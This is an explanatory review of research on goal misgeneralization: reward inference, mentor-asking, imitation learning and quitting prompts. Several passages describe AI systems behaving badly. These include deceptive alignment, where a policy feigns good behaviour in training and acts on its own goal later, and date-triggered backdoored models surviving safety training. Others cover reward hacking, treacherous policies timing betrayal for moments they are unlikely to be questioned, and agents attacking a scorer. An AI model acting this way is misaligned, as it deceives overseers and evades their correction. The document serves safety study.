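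Ngo and colleagues consider it an important open question how much a policy made of a single network plans toward internal goals. They cite some evidence that networks can learn the necessary components. In one study, networks learned to plan without being programmed to, and solved problems harder than those in training. In another, agents in a simple car-racing game learned to predict the outcomes of their actions as a by-product of learning to drive. The chess program AlphaZero, which plans explicitly, learned human concepts such as king safety. But a network can represent an outcome without using it as a goal. Ngo and colleagues expect internal goals to become more common as systems improve, because planning is often an efficient way to use limited data.

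If a policy plans towards an internal goal, researchers might eventually find that goal in the network and change it, but if the policy is closer to a collection of habits, there may be no single component to change. In either case, making an external reward model more pessimistic after training would have no effect on the policy unless the policy used that model or was trained on it again.

Another approach avoids the question by judging only behaviour. Nobody can observe a policy's inner goal directly, and a wrong goal matters because of what the system will do. Engineers can test whether the corridor robot still fetches coins in new buildings. But they can't test every situation, and a hypothesis about the robot's goal can suggest which untested situations are dangerous.

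Ngo and colleagues give the example of a policy that favours an action that training penalises, and that understands training will change it if it takes that action. If the policy considers only the immediate result, it takes the action and training corrects it. If it plans further ahead, it may behave as the designers want throughout training to avoid the correction, then act on its own goal afterwards, which is called deceptive alignment. A cautious reward would reinforce this policy as strongly as it would an honest policy with the same behaviour.

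In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained language models to behave well or badly depending on the date. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived later safety training. This shows that good behaviour in training is weak evidence about what a model will do when a cue changes. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the bad behaviour, because the researchers had trained it in on purpose.

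### Recovering the reward a model seems to follow

If a trained policy has no written reward, researchers can try to infer one from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this with human behaviour, and several recent projects apply it to language models.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback to recover a reward. It assumes the relation between rewards and probabilities used in direct preference optimization (DPO), so an answer's reward depends on how much likelier training made it. If $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, an answer that became 20 times as likely has a recovered reward $3\beta$ higher than one whose probability stayed the same. In practice, *IR³* trains a separate network on groups of five answers to the same prompt, one from the later model and four from the earlier one.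 The network learns to give the later model's answer the highest score. This requires samples from both models but not the original reward model.

To test the method, they trained versions of Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and tried to recover each one. The recovered rewards ranked answers much as the originals did, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89. They also retrained the earlier model with the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the resulting models to the ones they were meant to reproduce in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference in quality.

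Beigi and colleagues then split the recovered reward into features and looked for those that were unusually strong in known examples of reward hacking, such as padded answers. Penalising these features in further training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. An explicit reward can therefore help repair a model, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it.

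It is less clear what the method can show about new situations. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy. They also need about 100 to 500 examples of the hacking they are looking for, which limits the method's use against unexpected behaviour. Their test counts agreement with the training reward as success, whereas an audit for goal misgeneralization would have to find a difference between the policy's goal and that reward.

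The method could recover a reward that agrees perfectly with both $R_{\text{coin}}$ and $R_{\text{wall}}$ if engineers applied it to the original corridors. Applying it instead to recordings of the robot in a corridor with the coin in cell 1 would recover a reward that favours the wall, but the engineers could learn as much by watching the robot walk to the wall.

A policy's probabilities can be ambiguous for another reason. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) recovers a reward for each token from a language model that has learned to copy demonstrations. Under its assumptions, the log-probability of an action combines the immediate reward with the change in future prospects:

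$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

Over a whole answer, the $V$ terms cancel except for the first and last. The reward of an individual token is harder to isolate, since a token may be likely because it is itself rewarded or because it leads to reward later. For instance, if the robot usually steps right, the step itself may be rewarding or it may lead to a rewarding place. The robot would behave differently at a permeable wall depending on which explanation is correct.

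In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) respond to this kind of ambiguity by inferring a probability distribution over rewards. They describe each answer by a list of features $\phi$ from a language model and score it with a weighted sum $\theta^{\top}\phi$. Their evidence is pairs of answers, one from the original model and one from a model trained to avoid toxic text. They split the pairs into five rounds, each starting from the distribution the previous round produced.

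They then used the average inferred reward to train the original model. With the reward from only one round of evidence, the model learned to hack the reward, avoiding toxic words by producing repetitive or broken-off text. With the rewards from rounds two to five, toxicity on new prompts fell about as much as it did with the true reward, a toxicity classifier. This is good evidence that reducing uncertainty about a reward can make it safer to optimize, at least for prompts similar to those in the data.

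Bou and colleagues also report that uncertainty about an answer's reward rose with the answer's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. They conclude that the method reliably flags inputs where engineers can't trust the inferred reward. But much of this correlation follows from the formula for the score. The method gives each weight a separate variance $\sigma_i^2$, so the variance of the score is

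$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta^{\top}\phi) = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 \phi_i^2$$

The features are shifted and scaled so that their training average is zero. The variance therefore grows as an answer moves away from that average, whether or not people would find its quality ambiguous. A corridor that looks ordinary except for the coin's position might have features close to the average, and the variance would then be too low to signal a problem.

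Estimating a separate variance for each weight can also hide the ambiguity that matters most for goal misgeneralization. As with inverse reward design, recordings in which the coin and the wall always occur together constrain only the sum of their weights. Suppose each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the recordings measure the sum with an error variance of 1/99. The difference between the weights should keep its original variance of 2. But an approximation that treats the weights as independent can match the precisely known sum only by treating each weight as precisely known too. The fitting criterion that Bou and colleagues use gives each weight a variance of 0.01 and their difference a variance of 0.02. The engineers would therefore be far too confident about how much of the reward comes from the coin.

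This calculation uses a simplified kind of evidence, and its effect on a real language model would depend on the features. Still, it means that a distribution can shrink even when the evidence hasn't ruled out other goals. Evidence from situations where the goals conflict would be more convincing.

### Wrong goal or faulty reward in language models?

Recent cases of misbehaviour in language models are hard to classify in these terms. Anthropic's November 2025 study of misalignment arising from reward hacking starts with a faulty reward, which the model can exploit without doing what the designers want, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct throughout training. If the misbehaviour then spreads to situations where the faulty reward never encouraged it, the spread is a failure of generalization. A pessimistic reward estimate might have helped here if it had given the exploits a low score,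 because training would then have been less likely to reinforce them.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August 2026 report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded that an attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how an automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. They did not investigate earlier incidents in training, so their finding doesn't settle whether a faulty reward or goal misgeneralization caused the behaviour. Researchers could use Langosco and colleagues' test to distinguish the two, but they would need to know how the training reward scored similar attempts to cheat. A high score would point to a faulty reward.

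## Can an agent hedge between the goals its training leaves open?

If the training corridors can't show whether the robot should seek the coin or the wall, the robot needs another source of information. Pictures of the new building would show that the two goals can conflict, but not which one the engineers want. A person could settle that by choosing between the goals, or by taking over when the robot asks for help.

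### Learning two rewards from unlabelled levels

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to recover both goals from pictures of new levels. They used the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), a proprietary method, in five steps:

1. The agent trains on ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. A program records which situations earned a reward. Each record holds the last two images and the agent's action.
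2. The agent explores 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right. The program saves the first 50 time steps of each but receives no rewards.
3. ACE compares the new images with the training records and produces two reward hypotheses. One rewards reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewards getting the coin.
4. A person looks at a high-scoring image for each hypothesis and picks the one that shows success. A "prudent" version skips this step and averages the two rewards.
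5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in the new levels with the resulting reward. Its original training took 200 million steps.

The researchers then tested four agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
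| ACE, one human choice | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent barely beat the random one, which suggests that it mostly got coins by accident. In one level, the coin was behind the ordinary agent, but it kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

The prudent agent hedges by averaging over the possible rewards rather than planning for the worst case (maximin). The two rules agree when one trip can serve both goals with little loss of reward, as it could in the corridor. But if the detour lowered the score for visiting both places to 0.4 under either reward, an averaging agent would go to only one place, which averages 0.5, while a maximin agent would still visit both.

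Armstrong and colleagues write that the method uses no new reward information from the new levels. That is true of the prudent agent, but the human choice in step 4 adds one bit of new information about the reward. The best agent also missed the coin in 28% of levels. The researchers did not train an agent on the true reward in these levels, so it is unclear whether the misses came from an inaccurate reward or too little practice.

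Outsiders can't check how ACE finds its second hypothesis, but Armstrong and colleagues cite a published method, DivDis, that works on a similar principle. It trains one network with several outputs and penalises the mutual information between them on unlabelled data, meaning how much one output reveals about another. With two outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$, the aim is roughly

$$\min_{f_1, f_2}\; L(f_1) + L(f_2) + \lambda\, I\big(f_1(x);\, f_2(x)\big)$$

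where $L$ measures errors on the labelled training data and $x$ is an unlabelled example. Suppose recordings from a new building show the robot with the coin at the wall, with only the coin, only at the wall, and with neither, all equally often. If both outputs reward the wall, their mutual information is 1 bit. If one rewards the wall and the other the coin, it is 0, so the penalty favours the second pair. In the original corridors, any two outputs that fit the training data agree, so the penalty can't separate them.

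The new data must therefore include the change that matters, and collecting it must be safe. Exploring is harmless in CoinRun, but engineers with a real robot might film the building before letting it explore. The penalty also favors any disagreement between the rewards, even an irrelevant one, so it could produce two rewards that differ over the lighting.

If neither hypothesis is right, asking a person to choose between them can make matters worse. Suppose the engineers want the robot to leave coins that belong to somebody, but neither reward depends on ownership. A person shown the two pictures would probably choose the coin, and the robot would then take everyone's coins. To prevent this, the person needs a way to reject both options.

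### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used the language model GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They trained on the maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese, with the cheese placed in a region near the upper right corner. The region's size ranged from 1, where the cheese and its location were indistinguishable, to 10.

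After two thirds of the 75 million training steps, the researchers gave GPT-4 text descriptions of mazes and the mouse's routes, and asked how the mouse might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that training didn't distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of routes. GPT-4 chose the second route in a pair more often than the first, so they presented each pair in both orders. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it for the last third of training, in the original mazes.

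The mouse then earned more in the test mazes at seven of the ten region sizes, and about the same at the other three. The gain was largest at size 4. The feedback didn't help at size 1, because both goals lead to the same behaviour when the cheese never moves. The researchers seem to have trained only one agent per method at each size, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

GPT-4 could help without being good at solving mazes. It solved only 10% of them by itself, and the ones it solved all needed three moves or fewer. But it correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77 of 100 cases, where guessing would get about half right.

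Most of the information that resolved the ambiguity came from the prompt, which said that the mouse should get to the cheese in other environments too. If the engineers had left out part of what they wanted, GPT-4 would have had to guess it. GPT-4 suggested varying the cheese's position, but also many other things, such as the walls and the presence of fake cheese. The researchers, who already knew what was wrong, chose to vary the cheese's position.

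Nait El Barj and Sautory returned to the original mazes because they wanted a method for engineers who can't change the training environment. For engineers who can, continuing training in the new mazes with the learned reward would be more direct, as Armstrong and colleagues did in CoinRun. This extra training could have separated the two goals even at size 1.

### Acting only where plausible policies agree

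An agent can also hedge between predictions of what a trusted person would do, without inferring a reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that imitates a demonstrator in a world that never restarts, where one mistake can have lasting effects. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it can defer to a person, but it tries to copy that person instead of seeking reward.

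Each candidate policy starts with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the policies that gave that action a high probability. The program ranks the policies by weight. It keeps the $n$th policy if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of the top $n$. If $\Pi^{\alpha}$ is the set of policies it keeps and $h$ is the history so far, the program takes action $a$ by itself with probability

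$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^{\alpha}} \pi(a \mid h)$$

When the policies disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the program lets the demonstrator act with the remaining probability. Suppose the corridor robot has two candidates for what its engineer would do, and the coin is in cell 1.

| Action | Coin-seeker | Wall-seeker | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
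| Right | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Stay | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ask the engineer | | | 0.92 |

The robot never asks in the training corridors, where both candidates favour "right" equally, but here it asks 92% of the time. If the candidates start with equal weight, the wall-seeker's weight falls to 3% after the engineer steps left once and to 0.1% after a second step left. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the robot then drops the wall-seeker and heads for the coin unaided.

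Cohen and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's true policy is among the candidates. If its prior weight is $w$, it stays in the set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The probability $\theta_t$ of asking at step $t$ also shrinks over time, because

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Their final theorem concerns accidents. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator, as long as the true policy stays in the set and the world responds in the same way whoever chose the action.

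These guarantees are numerically very weak. With 3 actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the bound on asking would still hold if the program asked at every one of its first 7 quadrillion steps. Even over 100 steps, the accident theorem guarantees that an event's probability stays below 1% only if the demonstrator would cause it with probability below about $e^{-19{,}000{,}000}$.

A small simulation went much better. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave for good if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The program had about half a million candidate policies. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left. The program asked for help about 487 times per run and handled about 96% of the roughly 12,000 recommendations alone.

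If the true policy is not among the candidates, they can all choose the same wrong action. Suppose the engineer would walk around a coin that belongs to somebody, but the robot considers only the coin-seeker and the wall-seeker. When such a coin lies on the way to the wall, both candidates move right, so the robot takes the coin without asking the engineer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no program will model a real demonstrator exactly, but they think a close approximation may be enough if it rarely does anything dangerous.

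### Does this solve inner alignment?

Cohen presented the method on the AI Alignment Forum as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment means that a trained system pursues the goal its training was meant to instil. The danger here is that some candidate policies are treacherous, meaning they match the demonstrator until an important moment and then choose something harmful. Cohen claimed that asking for help whenever plausible models disagree limits what such policies can accomplish.

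In the 2021 discussion of the post, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worried that the program might need too many questions. If each treacherous policy chooses a different moment to betray, the program may need a question for each. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, every extra bit halves a policy's weight. Christiano thought that if the true policy were a trillion bits long, it might easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. The treacherous policy would then have about $10^{30}$ times the true policy's weight, and a number of questions proportional to that ratio would be unworkable.

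Cohen expected treacherous policies to need longer descriptions, because each has to compute the right answer and also decide when to betray. Christiano replied that a program isn't always longer than its parts, since a short program can generate a long one and run it. Cohen agreed to set his assumption aside for the sake of argument. He also expected ordinary observations to eliminate many wrong policies quickly, and treacherous policies to favour the same few important moments for betrayal, so that one question could expose many of them. Christiano doubted this, since competent treacherous policies would prefer moments when a question was unlikely.

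The researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that lets the program ask fewer questions when the demonstrator never acts at random. Suppose every choice is between two actions and the treacherous policies have a total weight of at most 0.1. The program acts only if the policies favouring one action outweigh the others by more than 0.1, so that action would lead even without the treacherous policies. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions in the simple case. But he thought there was a significant probability that treacherous policies have at least $2^{100}$ times the true policy's weight, which would still make the method impractical.

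Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", first objected that the method assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He withdrew this objection after Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, explained that the Bayesian calculation represents the training process, which selects among policies that may have their own goals. Hubinger still doubted that the method would work for real networks, because ordinary training finds one network without ranking every candidate, and networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. Kosoy suggested training from several random starting points and comparing the results, but this approach has the same weakness as an ensemble of reward models.

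Two later papers continue this work. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) responds to six arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, including one about deceptive alignment. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that keeping a reward-seeking agent close to a learned model of trusted behaviour may not be enough, and proposes a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

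### Noticing when to ask

An agent can run its trained policy and call a mentor when a situation seems unfamiliar, without needing a list of possible goals or policies. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the end, and a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 test levels and could ask the mentor to choose its next action.

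At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. Five measures of this uncertainty, such as the probability of the agent's most likely action, gave similar results, and the agent did better with any of them than without help. But it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and rarely when it encountered the coin.

The researchers then trained a detector to recognise ordinary observations and flag unusual ones. It worked better than the measures of uncertainty, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking the mentor for help with a fixed probability at every step did about as well as the detector and clearly better than the measures of uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect that these random requests helped because they brought in the mentor earlier.

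Trinh and colleagues estimated how much room for improvement remained by training programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. These did far better than every other method. A program that received the images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One that received the agent's internal features tended to ask near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, so a detector that relies on them can't detect that the coin has moved. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that their agent did almost as well when the coins were invisible.

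Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues in which the mentor, once called, keeps control for the rest of the level. Two simple rules did best. Under the first, the agent calls the mentor when its favourite action has a low probability. Under the second, it calls with a fixed probability at each step, like the random baseline of 2024, so it is more likely to have called the longer it spends on the level. If that probability is 1%, the chance that the agent has called the mentor is about 40% by step 50 and 95% by step 300, when it has probably missed the coin. More sophisticated detectors did no better than a random decision at the start of each level.

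Plaut points out that the time rule works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the corridor robot breaks a machine on reaching the wall, asking afterwards won't prevent the damage.

Detectors have helped a little with language models. A paper listed by MATS, a research programme, combined them with guard models, which check conversations for unsafe behaviour. On unfamiliar kinds of failure, adding two detectors raised the share of unsafe cases caught from 39% to 45%. Using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters produced a smaller gain.

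### Guarantees when a mistake can't be undone

Trial and error fails when the first error can't be undone. Plaut gives an example with two actions that the agent can't tell apart in advance. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent can't reverse its choice.

Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that a mentor can solve this problem under an assumption they call local generalization, which says that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, but less reliably the less similar they are. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks the mentor when its current state is unlike anything it has experienced. The number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if the number of questions grew as the square root of the number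 of steps, the agent would ask in 1% of the first 10,000 steps but only 0.1% of the first million. The result holds for any MDP and doesn't require restarts.

The mentor's actions supply the missing information here, so the intended goal doesn't have to be on any list. But the mentor must know that goal, because the theorem compares the agent only with the mentor. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, and the CoinRun experiments show how hard that is. A corridor with the coin in cell 1 looks almost the same, pixel by pixel, as one with the coin in cell 9, so the robot might not ask the mentor.

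When no mentor is available, the agent can fall back on something safe, such as doing nothing. Liaw and Plaut (cited in the same agenda) studied an agent that repeatedly chooses between its trained policy and a fallback that earns 0. They assume the policy's reward can't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar. Suppose the policy earns 1 in a fully familiar situation and can lose at most 2 per unit of distance from it. At a distance of 0.5 it earns at least 0, and at a distance of 3 it could earn −5. The agent tries its policy in nearby situations, gives up on it where the results are bad, and uses the fallback in distant ones. If situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, its average loss compared with the best choices tends to zero.

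Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, this one learns from the reward it receives after deployment, so it has no protection if that reward is wrong.

A policy with the wrong goal might also avoid asking, even if it could detect the ambiguity. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking. He intends the approach for use during training, when designers could give the agent a reason to ask by making it uncertain about its objective, rather than for catching a misaligned agent later.

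### Letting a language model quit

Many office tasks have no obvious mentor to train, so Bonagiri, Plaut and colleagues tested quitting in a 2025 study that Plaut summarises. They ran 12 language models on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tool-use tasks. Another language model gave each attempt separate safety and helpfulness scores from 0 to 3. The table shows the average changes from the standard prompt.

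| Addition to the prompt | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in certain situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The second prompt told the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, needed more information about the task or its situation, or didn't know enough to judge the risks. Gemini, Claude and GPT models responded more strongly than the open-weight models. Their average safety gain was 0.64, though some also lost more helpfulness.

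The researchers did not test a prompt that asked for caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the difference. They also used only one benchmark. And quitting doesn't reveal which goal is right, so the task stays unfinished until someone supplies that information.

An instruction to quit when the task is unclear helps with ambiguous goals only if the model notices the ambiguity. ToolEmu doesn't test this. A closer test would be to give the same instruction to Mishra and colleagues' models, which had learned to choose option A, and check whether they quit when the correct answer was no longer A.
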